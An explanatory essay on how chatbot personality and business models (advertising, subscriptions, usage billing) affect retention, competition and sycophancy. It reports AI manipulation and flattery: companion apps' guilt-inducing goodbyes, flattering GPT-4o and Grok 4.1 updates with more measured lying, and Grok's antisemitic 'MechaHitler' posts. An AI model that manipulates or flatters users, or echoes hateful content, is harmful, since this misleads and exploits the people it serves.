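People can also use a chatbot more because of something they don't enjoy. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues examined how popular companion apps responded when users said goodbye. The apps often replied with emotional appeals that, for instance, made users feel guilty for leaving or hinted that they were about to miss something. In experiments, these replies kept people chatting after saying goodbye, mostly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The replies also made people feel manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app.

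The heaviest users fared worst in OpenAI's month-long trial with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, so heavy use doesn't mean that a chatbot is doing someone good. In the trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers gave participants different kinds of conversation topics, collected more than 300,000 messages, and measured outcomes including loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use. They didn't compare a flattering chatbot with a candid one, so the trial can't show whether flattery contributed.

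Even ratings collected over several weeks can be hard to interpret. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) tested differently styled versions of a chatbot that coached people to exercise. On average, participants found the version without empathy more useful and were more willing to follow its advice. But their willingness increased more within each week of using the empathetic version. A developer could choose either version, depending on whether it looked at the average or the trend. Each participant also used several versions in turn, so impressions of one may have affected ratings of the next.

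Together, these studies suggest that first impressions predict later preference well when people value the conversation itself. Someone who wants to feel understood gets that at once, and three weeks of use didn't weaken its appeal. First impressions are less reliable when users want a correct answer and will eventually find out whether they got one, or when a trick, such as a guilt-inducing goodbye, keeps them talking against their wishes.

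Flattery is most likely to stay popular where its harm is hard to trace. A person who finds her friends slightly less satisfying after three weeks of using a flattering chatbot has little reason to suspect the chatbot, which still seems to understand her. She may keep choosing it while the problem continues.

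## Whether personality makes users stay or leave

People who prefer a flattering chatbot in an experiment may still keep using the one they already have. Showing that personality moves users between companies would require changing only a chatbot's personality, then counting how many people left or arrived and which rivals they went to or came from. OpenAI's A/B test of the flattering GPT‑4o update came closest. People returned to that version more often, but return visits don't show whether anyone gave up a rival. Outsiders have to rely on public events, in which personality usually changed along with several other things.

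### GPT‑4o's removal and retirement

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT‑4o in ChatGPT with GPT‑5, which many users found colder. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI also removed its other older models, and that early users found GPT‑5 making basic mistakes in mathematics and logic. OpenAI said the router that chose a model for each message failed for part of the day, which made GPT‑5 seem "way dumber" than it was. Someone who quit ChatGPT that week may therefore have left because they missed GPT‑4o's warmth or because GPT‑5 made mistakes.

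The protest was intense but came from few people. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts that 381 accounts made on X with the hashtag #Keep4o between 6 and 14 August. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT‑4o and 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks, while others objected mainly to losing the choice. OpenAI restored GPT‑4o within 24 hours, but only for paying subscribers.

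In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) followed the hashtag until March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts, about ten each. Of the posts clear enough to classify, only 2.3% were mainly about alternatives. That category includes ways of reaching GPT‑4o outside ChatGPT, so the share about moving to a rival was smaller. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship and 31% mentioned its style or the quality of its responses.

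A hashtag is a poor way to find users who left, since anyone who quietly moved to Gemini had little reason to keep posting. Both Wu and Lai draw on the economist Albert Hirschman, who distinguished "exit" (leaving) from "voice" (complaining in the hope of change). People are more likely to complain together when leaving is hard, so the volume of protest may mean these users felt tied to ChatGPT.

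In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT‑4o on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day (OpenAI, 2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, put this at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. If OpenAI meant 0.1% of its weekly users, who numbered between 700 million and a billion, the figure would be 700,000 to a million.

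Most of ChatGPT's users couldn't have chosen GPT‑4o by then, because they didn't pay. ChatGPT had about 50 million consumer subscribers in February, so 700,000 to a million people would be 1.4% to 2% of them. Several other things also held the number down:

- Subscribers had to find a setting that displayed older models.
- From September, ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked.
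- GPT‑5.1 and GPT‑5.2 had come out in the meantime, and OpenAI said that feedback from GPT‑4o's admirers had shaped their personalities.
- Anyone who had already left for a rival was no longer in the count.

The 0.1% therefore understates how many people had liked GPT‑4o. But even 2% of subscribers is a small group, and some must have stayed after the retirement. ChatGPT's traffic shows no obvious loss either. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026), based on its own estimates of website traffic, describes visits as roughly flat between June 2025 and May 2026.

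Flat traffic doesn't prove that personality had no effect, because gains and losses can cancel out. In *OpenAI Seems Really Confused About Why People Use ChatGPT*, Al-Sibai reports that OpenAI's Nick Turley said the reaction to GPT‑5 showed "how polarized users can be", with some loving GPT‑4o and others insisting that GPT‑5 was better. If 3% of users left because the new model was cold and 3% arrived because it was less gushing, the total would stay the same. OpenAI could check this by comparing subscribers, who got GPT‑4o back in August, with free users, who didn't, after allowing for the two groups' different habits before the launch. It has published no such comparison.

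Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that some of GPT‑4o's admirers were building their own versions through OpenAI's service for developers, where the company still sold access to the model. They were willing to do some programming to keep that particular personality rather than use its replacement or switch to a competitor.

### Grief after a companion's update

Personality should matter most in companion apps, where people pay for the conversation. In February 2023, Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors. The change also affected adult subscribers in other countries, and some took it as a romantic rejection.

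Julian De Freitas and his colleagues compared this update with the launch of GPT‑5. They classified 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT, covering the 30 days before and after each update (Boles, 2026, *Chatbot attachment issues*).

| | Replika, 2023 | ChatGPT, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
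| Posts about losing an attachment that also mentioned mental health | about 20% | about 15% |

Users of both products wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become someone else. The larger rise at Replika fits the idea that people are more attached to a companion than to a general assistant. But Replika also removed a feature without warning, whereas OpenAI advertised GPT‑5 in advance.

People with a complaint are more likely to post, so the rise in negative posts doesn't mean that a quarter of Replika's users became unhappy. De Freitas noted that Reddit users probably use Replika more than average and that the study detected distressed language, not clinical illness. The larger limitation for understanding competition is that the researchers measured what people wrote, not whether they cancelled. A grieving user might leave at once or keep subscribing in the hope that the company restores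 her companion.

An earlier study of Soulmate, a companion app that shut down, suggests that attachment can also lead people to another service. Lai describes how some users thought their companion's personality could move with them and tried to recreate it elsewhere, while others believed it existed only in Soulmate and mourned it as dead. Attachment to a personality keeps users with a company only while they can't find that personality anywhere else.

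### How ChatGPT lost share

Usage shifted between assistants in 2025 and 2026, although estimates of how much vary widely. The table uses figures from four measurement companies. Fortune (2026) reported those from Apptopia, which tracks apps; The American Bazaar reported Sensor Tower's; and EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reported Graphite's.

| Measure | Period | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
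|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website visits (Similarweb) | June 2025 to May 2026 | 76% → 53% | under 9% → about 27% | 2% → 9% |
| App market share (Apptopia) | January 2025 to January 2026 | 69% → 45% | 15% → 25% | – |
| Market share (Sensor Tower) | January to May 2026 | 50% → 46% | 28% in May | 10% in May |
| Web and app sessions, six chatbots (Graphite) | September 2026 | over 81% | – | – |

ChatGPT has about half or four-fifths of the market, depending on the measure. Estimates also differ for smaller rivals. Apptopia put Grok's share at 15% in January, while Sensor Tower put it below 5% in May. Different counting methods probably explain as much of that gap as any change in use.

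An assistant's share can also fall without users leaving it. If ChatGPT's visits stayed level while its share fell from 76% to 53%, total visits to all the assistants must have grown by about 43%, with all the growth going to rivals. Some of it came from newcomers who had never used ChatGPT, and some from ChatGPT users who added a second assistant. ChatGPT's visits could also have stayed level while old users steadily left, if enough new ones replaced them.

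Gemini gained the most, with its share of web traffic rising from 5.4% to 18.2% in the year to 25 December 2025, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's market share falls to 68 percent as Gemini closes in*. Based on Similarweb's estimate for June, roughly three-quarters of that gain came in the second half of the year, which includes the months after GPT‑5 replaced GPT‑4o in August. Gemini was already gaining before August, and Google released Gemini 3 that autumn, although a colder ChatGPT could also have sent some people to Google. Similarweb attributes the rise mainly to distribution, because Google can put Gemini in front of people who already use its search engine, Android phones and office software. Image tools may also have helped, since image and video generation was the most requested feature in a late-2025 survey of chatbot users.

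Claude's growth came later and was more sudden. Rijo (2026), in *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds*, reported that visits to Claude's website rose from 203 million in January 2026 to 824 million in April, then levelled off at around 950 million from May to August. PPC Land also cites Comscore figures in which Claude grew by 130% between February and March.

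OpenAI retired GPT‑4o in the middle of this jump in visits, but the model's admirers can't account for much of the growth. Even if a million of them had switched to Claude and visited its website once a day, they would have added about 30 million visits a month, or 5% of the increase.

Coding ability is a better explanation. Similarweb credits Claude's gains to developers and other heavy users. *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, an analysis by the OECD's AI team, found that Claude's visitors overlap strongly with those of the programming websites GitHub and Stack Overflow. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (April 2026) linked OpenAI's missed sales targets to Anthropic's progress in coding and with businesses.

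Politics also played some part. The American Bazaar reported that OpenAI's $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense set off a surge in ChatGPT uninstalls. This is one of the few cases in which measured departures closely followed a specific event, and the event was unrelated to how ChatGPT talks.

Claude's personality may still have contributed. Less than 1% of the traffic to Claude's website came from paid sources, and people who recommend a chatbot to a friend may do so partly because they enjoy talking to it. Traffic figures can't show whether people recommended Claude for that reason or because it writes working code.

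### Why people choose an assistant

Surveys that ask users why they chose an assistant don't always offer personality as an answer. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, surveyed people from online technology communities and professional networks in late 2025. Respondents rated nine possible reasons for adopting each assistant, which included answer quality, speed, design and price but not warmth, humour or tone.

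| Assistant | Highest-rated reason | Average rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Interface design | 4.06 |
| Claude | Suitability for work | 3.84 |
| DeepSeek | Recommendation by others | 4.02 |
| Grok | Content policy | 3.69 |

Grok's result comes closest to personality, since a chatbot that refuses less also comes across as less prim. Only 26 people rated Grok, however.

Respondents could also describe their biggest frustration in their own words. Of the 170 answers, 22% were about invented facts, 15% about refusals and censorship, and 8% about long-winded replies. Only five people (3%) mentioned sycophancy, mostly in Claude, which had the highest average satisfaction in the survey, though by a negligible margin. Flattery doesn't seem to have been a common complaint among these users, but this count, like the one from Reddit, misses anyone who enjoys it.

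Awan and colleagues also asked 69 paying ChatGPT users what they would do if the price rose by 25%. About 44% said they would keep their plan, 22% would move to a cheaper one, 20% would switch to a competitor and 14% would stop using AI tools. The price rise was hypothetical, and people often do less than they predict. Asking subscribers what they would do if ChatGPT became colder or more flattering would give a rough idea of how much its personality matters to them.

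### Using several assistants at once

People can use a second assistant without leaving the first, which economists call multi-homing. In the same survey, 82% of respondents had used at least two assistants in the previous six months, and 53% had used at least three. But Apptopia (2026) found that only about 20% of AI users were using at least two AI apps.

The survey reached enthusiasts, four-fifths of whom used a chatbot daily, and it counted any use over half a year. Apptopia counted only apps, so someone with ChatGPT on her phone and Gemini in her browser would count as using one chatbot. The share of ordinary users who use more than one probably lies between the two figures. Users of smaller assistants are the most likely to do so, and the OECD team found that they almost always use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as well.

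Multi-homing makes the effect of personality harder to detect. Suppose the owner of the soup café visits ChatGPT ten times a week, then starts asking Claude about her accounts five times a week because it flatters her less. ChatGPT's share of her visits falls from 100% to 67%, although she uses it as much as before. If she later asks Claude about everything except recipes, OpenAI loses most of her visits but still counts her as an active user.

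Awan and colleagues conclude that switching takes almost no effort, because many of their respondents use several assistants and a user can simply open another browser tab. That may be true for their respondents, but people who already use three assistants find it easiest to move. The survey contains some evidence that others may be less ready to switch. People whose first assistant was ChatGPT rated it 4.16 out of 5 on average, while people who started with another assistant rated it 2.82. The first group may have grown used to its manner, or those who disliked it may have left before the survey, which would raise the average among those who remained.

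Retention figures are also hard to attribute to personality. Rijo reported that the share of new Claude users still active after six months rose from 25% to 45%. For ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg Law, the Wall Street Journal reported only that the rate at which subscribers leave "remains a challenge". Claude's improvement is large, but many of its recent users came for work, and someone whose job depends on a tool will return to it whatever its tone.

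### What it costs to switch

Users who move to a new assistant lose some of what they have built up with the old one. *One Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of people who use several assistants, found that switching often meant explaining the background again, rewording requests and copying over parts of earlier conversations. The more an assistant remembers about a user, the more of this work the user faces when leaving. Memory was also the second most requested feature in Awan and colleagues' survey.

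A rival can make switching easier with a tool that imports the memories stored by another assistant. The tool could transfer details about the café owner's rent and suppliers, and her dislike of bullet points. It can't transfer her habit of opening ChatGPT without thinking, or a feeling that one chatbot understands her. Similarweb found that ChatGPT's users visit its website 11.9 times a month on average, compared with 8.6 for Claude's, and attributes the difference to how long users have had each product.

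Attachment is an unusual switching cost because a company can destroy it by accident. When OpenAI removed GPT‑4o, its admirers had to get used to a new personality whether they stayed or left. In Wu's study, 28% of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT‑4o said that nothing else, including OpenAI's newer models, was an adequate replacement. A company that depends on attachment therefore has a reason to change its chatbot's personality slowly, even when the change would be an improvement.

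High switching costs make it less urgent to please existing users. Suppose the café owner values her assistant at $20 a month and a rival at $23, but the trouble of switching, spread over the time she expects to use the rival, amounts to $5 a month. The rival is then worth only $18 a month to her, so she stays. Her current assistant could lose almost $2 of its monthly value before she had a reason to leave.

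But the same costs make a new user more valuable, because she will stay longer. If a fraction q of users leave each month and each one brings in m dollars a month, then

value of a new user = m / q

Claude's retention figures show how much this can matter. If people leave at a steady rate, six-month retention of 25% means that about 21% leave each month and the average user stays for just under five months. At 45%, about 12% leave each month and the average stay is eight months. If each user brings in $10 a month, a new user would be worth about $48 in the first case and $80 in the second. These calculations assume that everyone is equally likely to leave in any month, which is rarely true. A better product can also improve retention, but the same improvement caused by memory or attachment would increase a new user's value just as much.

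Companies in such a market compete hardest before people have settled on an assistant. This favours whatever appeals in the first few conversations. That may be image tools or a free trial, but it may also be a tendency to agree with users, since people in experiments immediately liked chatbots that agreed with them. A user who later tires of the praise may by then have a year of saved memories that they could lose by switching.

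A company usually gives new and long-standing users the same model, so it can't easily appeal to the first group and neglect the second. OpenAI has a strong reason to care about first impressions because ChatGPT is still gaining users quickly. Multi-homing, or using more than one assistant, gives companies a reason to care about established users too. An established user with two assistants can send her next question to whichever one she trusts more, without cancelling anything or moving her saved memories, so a company has to keep her trust even when it is in no danger of losing her account.

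## How advertising, subscriptions and business contracts reward different behaviour

Every chatbot company wants to keep its users, but whether it profits from another hour of conversation depends on who pays. In an attention market, a company gives people a free service and sells their attention to advertisers, as commercial radio and Facebook do. Its income is roughly

ad income = users × visits per user × ads per visit × income per ad

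An assistant that people enjoy talking to could raise the first three, but income per ad depends on what advertisers pay for. *Ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's help page for advertisers, lists billing by view or by click. Most campaigns are now billed by the click or aim for outcomes such as a sale, according to the company's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI may therefore earn almost nothing from an hour of gossip, but it can earn a few dollars from ten minutes spent comparing ovens if the user clicks an ad.

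OpenAI picks ads by auction and gives relevant ones an advantage. Suppose one advertiser bids $5 a click and 1% of viewers are expected to click, while another bids $3 and 2% are expected to. The second ad is worth 6 cents per view and the first 5, so the second wins. In a typical auction of this kind, the winner pays just enough to stay ahead, here $2.50 a click.

Chatbot advertising is more profitable when the company can better predict what a user wants. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, describes a custom language model that infers users' intentions over several messages. Mobile Dev Memo's *Understanding the privileged position of chatbot advertising* argues that a long chat reveals more than a single search. It adds that when a chat is unrelated to shopping, the company can still target ads using advertisers' data, as social media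 companies do. A warm assistant that gets people to talk about their plans could therefore be worth more to advertisers than a curt one, even if both give the same advice.

### What another hour of use earns

Suppose an assistant gives 20 answers in an hour of use, and each answer costs the company half a cent in computing. Free users see four ads an hour and click on 1% of them, and each click earns the company $4. Subscribers pay $20 a month however much they use the assistant, and businesses pay 2 cents per answer. These prices are invented, though $4 is within the range of maximum bids that OpenAI suggests to new advertisers.

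| Contract | Extra income | Computing cost | Extra profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | $0.16 | $0.10 | +$0.06 |
| Flat subscription, same chance of cancelling | $0 | $0.10 | −$0.10 |
| Flat subscription, 1 point less likely to cancel | $1.00 | $0.10 | +$0.90 |
| Payment by usage | $0.40 | $0.10 | +$0.30 |

With advertising, a company would profit from an extra hour of use only if the click rate on its ads were above about 0.6%. A free version without ads always loses money on the extra hour, which gives companies a reason to limit free messages.

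With a flat subscription, the company, like a gym, profits most from members who pay but rarely come. But if keeping a subscriber is worth $100 in future profit, as the third row assumes, the extra hour pays for itself if it makes her a tenth of a percentage point less likely to cancel. Subscriptions therefore remove the reason to prolong conversations for their own sake, but they leave a strong reason to make the assistant hard to give up.

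Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI, which sell subscriptions alongside free versions, show the difference. Character.AI has claimed that its millions of users spend hours a day with its chatbots, according to a TechCrunch report republished by BusinessGhana (2025). At a flat price, those hours cost the company money, but it can still profit if they make people too attached to cancel. The guilt-inducing goodbyes that De Freitas and his colleagues studied would hurt a subscription business, because they prolonged conversations but made people more inclined to quit the app.

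### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI published its advertising rules in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), before it showed any ads. Ads appear below answers, carry a label and do not influence what ChatGPT says. They may not appear near sensitive subjects such as mental health or politics, or be shown to users OpenAI believes are under 18. Advertisers can't see conversations. OpenAI also promises always to offer an ad-free paid plan, and says it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT.

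The last promise covers how long people stay but not how often they come back. Three months earlier, OpenAI's leaders had set a target for daily users. Return visits create more chances to show ads, even if each visit is short.

OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026, for adults on the free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month. PPC Land's *ChatGPT opens ads to 700M users* lists the ad-free Plus and Pro plans at $20 and $200. Free users can also turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). In that post, OpenAI reported in March that ads had not affected measures of users' trust, but gave no figures.

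ChatGPT's advertising revenue reached an annualized rate of $1 billion by the end of August, and the number of advertisers rose from 20,000 at that point to more than 100,000 in October, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the rate was $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, EconoTimes reported in *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026).

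These rates project a short period's revenue over a full year, and Cyber Monday is one of the best days of the year for selling ads. If ad revenue grew steadily between the milestones and December keeps up the $3 billion pace, ads will bring in about $900 million in 2026. That is less than 3% of the roughly $35 billion in total revenue OpenAI expects, and well below the $2.5 billion in ad revenue it forecast in April, according to The Daily Upside's *OpenAI notches $1 billion ad milestone*.

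OpenAI still earns very little from each free user. Its $2 billion a year in ad revenue comes to about $1.80 for each of the roughly 1.1 billion weekly users who don't pay. A Plus subscriber pays $240 a year, about as much as 130 free users bring in. Some free users live in countries without ads, so the figure is higher for those who see them, but for now OpenAI gains far more by turning a free user into a subscriber than by keeping that user chatting.

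That could change. OpenAI needs about $200 billion in annual revenue by 2030 to become profitable, according to internal forecasts reported in Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*. If ads supplied a fifth of that from 2 billion free users, each user would have to bring in $20 a year, eleven times the present amount. OpenAI could reach that figure with more visits, more ads per visit or more valuable ads. MarTech's *OpenAI tests multi-advertiser ad placements in ChatGPT* reports that the company is already testing several advertisers in one space, which adds ads without lengthening conversations.

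Advertising could also encourage flattery even if no answer contains paid content. If ChatGPT calls the soup café brilliant, its owner will soon ask about ovens, insurance and leases, all of which have advertisers, but she won't if it talks her out of the plan. OpenAI's rules forbid shaping answers to increase ad income. But if staff compared candidate models partly by ad income, they could choose the more encouraging one without knowing why it earned more, much as an A/B test favoured the flattering GPT‑4o update.

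Outsiders would struggle to detect whether advertising had biased a chatbot's answers. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that labels on ads don't help, because users can't inspect the training that produced the answer above them. Researchers could ask the same questions from accounts with and without ads, and a difference in the answers would be worrying. Finding no difference would be less informative, because if the same model serves both kinds of account, a bias trained into it would affect both equally.

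### Google, Meta and Anthropic

Google has become more open to putting ads in its Gemini app. In December 2025, its head of global ads, Dan Taylor, wrote that there were "no current plans" to do so, according to PPC Land's *Google denies Gemini ads despite advertiser briefings on 2026 rollout*. By April 2026, Google's chief business officer said the company was open to the idea. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism then found a job listing for a director to build ads into Gemini and use several messages to infer when someone might want to buy something, as Horne (2026) reported in *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context*. After the Bureau contacted Google, the company replaced "Ads" in the job title with "Monetization" but did not change the description. It has not said when ads might appear.

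Google already shows ads in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine. Since October, its privacy policy has let information from a user's connected Gmail, Photos and Drive shape those ads, according to *Google Privacy Update Lets Connected Apps Shape AI Mode Ads* (Osmundson, 2026). Chatbot ads also predate those in ChatGPT. Microsoft has placed sponsored listings below Copilot's answers since 2023, according to EMARKETER's *Google’s eyes long-rumored Gemini ad debut*.

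Meta can profit from a conversation without showing an ad in it. The company announced in October 2025 that it would use people's exchanges with Meta AI to choose the posts and ads they see on its apps. Someone who chats about hiking may later see ads for boots on Instagram. Meta said it would not use conversations about subjects such as religion, health or politics this way. Because the other conversations can reveal what people are interested in, a friendly chatbot that people confide in would help Meta's main business even if the chatbot earned no money directly.

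Anthropic has refused advertising altogether. Its policy statement, *Claude is a space to think*, rules out both sponsored links beside conversations and paid influence on answers. Its main argument is that even separate, labelled ads would give the company a reason to increase how long and how often people use Claude, although the most useful conversation may be a short one. It also predicts that ad incentives tend to expand once revenue targets depend on them.

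The argument about time spent is sound, but Anthropic goes too far when it says that Claude's only incentive is to give a helpful answer. Anthropic sells subscriptions, so it also gains when people feel unable to do without Claude. Refusing ads also gives up less revenue for a company with a small consumer audience than it would for OpenAI, and Anthropic turned the refusal into a selling point with a Super Bowl campaign, which PPC Land covered in *Anthropic drops millions on Super Bowl ad savaging OpenAI's ChatGPT ad pivot*. Anthropic also leaves room to change the policy, promising to explain its reasons if it ever revisits it.

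### Buyers who check the work

When a business pays by usage, every extra answer brings the seller money, as it does with advertising, but the buyer sees the bill and can compare what two assistants charge to finish the same job. In the worked example, the seller earns 30 cents more if a job takes an hour longer than it should. If the customer is worth $3,000 a year in profit, that 30 cents isn't worth even a 0.02% risk of losing the customer.

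Mistakes cost a business customer much more than the assistant does. Suppose an assistant praises a programmer's faulty billing code, and her team later spends five hours finding and fixing the error. At $60 an hour, the repair costs $300, as much as 750 hours of the assistant's work. A rival that caught the error would be better value even at twice the price.

Programmers find out especially quickly when a chatbot has praised bad code, whether or not they want to know. The code fails to run, fails an automatic test or annoys a colleague who reviews it. The chatbot never flattered that colleague, so she has no reason to think the code is better than it is.

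Anthropic depends heavily on business customers, which provided about 80% of its revenue, according to a late 2025 Reuters report. In December 2025, Search Engine Land described the company as gaining ground with these customers as the "safer, more predictable" supplier. Predictability matters to a firm that builds a model into its own product because a sudden change in the model's manner affects all of that firm's customers.

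Business contracts don't guarantee candour, though. Many charge a fixed fee per employee, which works like a subscription. OpenAI's offer to California's public agencies in December 2026, also reported by EconoTimes, waived a monthly fee per user and halved the price of usage, so its usual contract apparently charges for both. A manager who buys assistants for a marketing department may judge them by how much the staff like them, and the staff may prefer assistants that praise their work.

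A model can also be strict about code while agreeing too readily with users on other subjects. Yang and colleagues followed the open model OLMo 3 through its training and found that it agreed more with users' opinions during a stage that rewarded only answers a computer could check. Programmers' demands may therefore do little to help the café owner, even if she uses the same model.

### How far chatbots resemble social media

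Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told TechCrunch that AI companies have an incentive to increase use, and therefore an indirect incentive for sycophancy to the extent that users like it. He added that things people enjoy in small doses can lead to larger effects they dislike. According to the same article, Meta's own research in 2020 linked Instagram to poorer body image among teenage girls, and the company played this down. A company whose income depends on use can therefore be slow to act even on good evidence of harm.

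Chatbot companies have adopted many of social media companies' methods. They count daily users, run A/B tests, and benefit when opening the app becomes a habit. They also personalise the product, and can go further than a social feed, which can only choose from posts that other people wrote.

Showing one more post costs a social network almost nothing, and its users supplied the post for free, but a chatbot company has to pay for the computing behind each answer. OpenAI took in $20 billion in 2025 and used computing that cost an estimated $9 billion or more, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*. Part of the $9 billion probably went on training models, so it doesn't give the cost of an answer, but with computing bills this large, a chatbot company can't treat every extra minute of use as profit. This restraint on seeking more use will weaken as computing gets cheaper.

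People usually open a chatbot to get something done, and they can tell whether it worked more easily than they can judge whether an evening of scrolling through social media was worthwhile. More than 100 million people also pay for ChatGPT, while most social media users pay nothing. OpenAI relies on this difference in its reply to critics, saying that its long-term focus is on products that people value enough to pay for, and that ads let those who can't pay use better models. Amanda Askell, who leads work on Claude's behaviour at Anthropic, told reporters that good friends tell people the truth when they need to hear it and "don't just try to capture our attention".

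Chatbots flattered users before they carried ads, so ads don't seem to be the source of the flattery, even though the comparison with social media suggests they are. Rozado, in *The Age of AI Flattery*, simulated 2,400 conversations in which a user pushed back against a chatbot's first answer. Depending on the model, between about 10% and more than 50% of the replies contained hints of flattery. Newer models such as GPT‑4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet flattered more often than GPT‑3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The test was informal, another language model judged the replies, and Conlon and Schwardmann found no such increase in a larger set of models. But OpenAI had trained its models in Rozado's test before ChatGPT carried any ads, and Claude still carries none.

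## Products that sell a distinct personality

Besides competing on charm, a company can offer a chatbot with a personality that its rivals have avoided, such as one that is rude, flirts or argues back. Several companies have tried this, and most of the unusual personalities that survived are options that users must select.

### Grok's rebellious streak

Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok in November 2023 to paying subscribers of his social network, X. Pringle (2023) introduced it in *Meet Grok* as a challenger to ChatGPT with "a bit of wit and a rebellious streak". According to DW's *Musk to integrate xAI startup with social media platform X*, xAI also promised answers to "spicy questions" that most other systems reject, and told people who hate humour not to use Grok.

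By 2025 Grok's rebellious personality had become political. When Grok stated, correctly, that right-wing violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016, Musk accused it of parroting the media. In early July, xAI changed Grok's system prompt to tell it to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that are "well substantiated". By 8 July, Grok was posting antisemitic stereotypes, praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler" (NPR, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025). Neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust. Turkey blocked some access to Grok, and xAI removed the instruction about political incorrectness that day.

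xAI's apology gave a different cause. A software update on Monday night had accidentally restored some old instructions and ran for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The old instructions included telling Grok to match the tone of the post it was answering and to keep its replies engaging. The timing fits this account, since the worst posts came after Monday night and the other instruction dated from the weekend. But xAI withdrew both, so it can't have thought the newer one harmless.

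Musk attributed the episode to Grok being "too compliant to user prompts". If he was right, it was partly an extreme case of sycophancy, in which Grok gave antisemitic responses to users who wanted them. An edgy personality does not prevent sycophancy, because a chatbot can insult everyone else while agreeing with the user.

Musk also wrote that he had spent hours trying to use the system prompt to steer Grok between two political extremes, and he blamed the underlying model for his failure, according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*. Within days of the apology, xAI launched animated companions for subscribers. They included Ani, an anime-style woman who flirted with users and became more explicit as they raised her affection score, and a red panda that also came in a foul-mouthed version. Critics objected that children could access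 the companions, but xAI kept them and added more.

The next large change made Grok warmer. xAI used reinforcement learning to improve the style and personality of Grok 4.1, released in November 2025, with other AI models scoring its answers, according to LLM Stats' *Grok-4.1*. Users preferred the new version to the old one in 64.78% of comparisons, equivalent to a lead of about 106 Elo points. A year later, only 24 points separated first place from seventh on Arena.

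xAI's own tests showed what came with it. On a scale where lower is better, sycophancy rose from 0.07 for Grok 4 to 0.19 for the new model when it reasoned before answering and 0.23 when it didn't, as reported in The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy*. The measured rate of lying rose too, from 0.43 to 0.49 and 0.46. In Gizmodo's *They Updated Grok. It's Very Eager to Please*, a reporter posed as a parent who wanted to stop an adult child's gender transition. ChatGPT 5.1 replied that this wasn't the parent's place, while Grok 4.1 was much more accommodating. The release changed many things at once, so the push for personality may not explain the whole increase, but users clearly didn't hold the extra sycophancy against it.

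xAI then adopted a more conventional remedy. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), the company says that during training a language model judges the severity of harmful behaviour, a category in which it includes sycophancy, and that bad cases lower the reward. Later Grok models scored low for flattery on AA-PersonalityBench, a comparison of rival chatbots. That could reflect the old rebellious brand, but it is also what ordinary training against sycophancy would produce.

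### Casts of characters at Meta and Character.AI

Meta first responded to ChatGPT's popularity by offering a variety of personalities. In September 2023 it announced 28 AI characters for its apps, several of which had the faces of celebrities such as Kendall Jenner and Snoop Dogg. Meta dropped the celebrity characters in less than a year and gave users tools to build their own. In January 2025, people noticed some of the remaining profiles that Meta itself had created, with invented families and life stories. Meta deleted the profiles after people mocked them and complained.

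A more serious reversal followed in August 2025, when Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules for its chatbots had allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the rules. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, said its examples of such conversations were mistaken, and removed them after Reuters asked about them. The rules don't show how often such conversations took place, but they are stronger evidence about the company than a shocking chat log would be, because a model can produce a shocking reply against its maker's wishes, whereas Meta's staff wrote and approved these rules.

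In January 2026, Meta suspended teenagers' access to its characters while it prepared a new version, but adults kept theirs. Meta can treat characters as an experiment because its income comes from advertising across apps that people would open anyway.

Two former Google engineers founded Character.AI and opened its app to the public in 2022, promising that anyone could invent a character and talk to it. The company has reported about 20 million monthly users. Users have made millions of characters, from fictional heroes to therapists and bullies, so the company doesn't have to decide how warm or blunt its chatbot should be. Because the app displays how many chats a character has had, popular characters attract more users, and habit-forming ones can spread without anyone at the company designing them.

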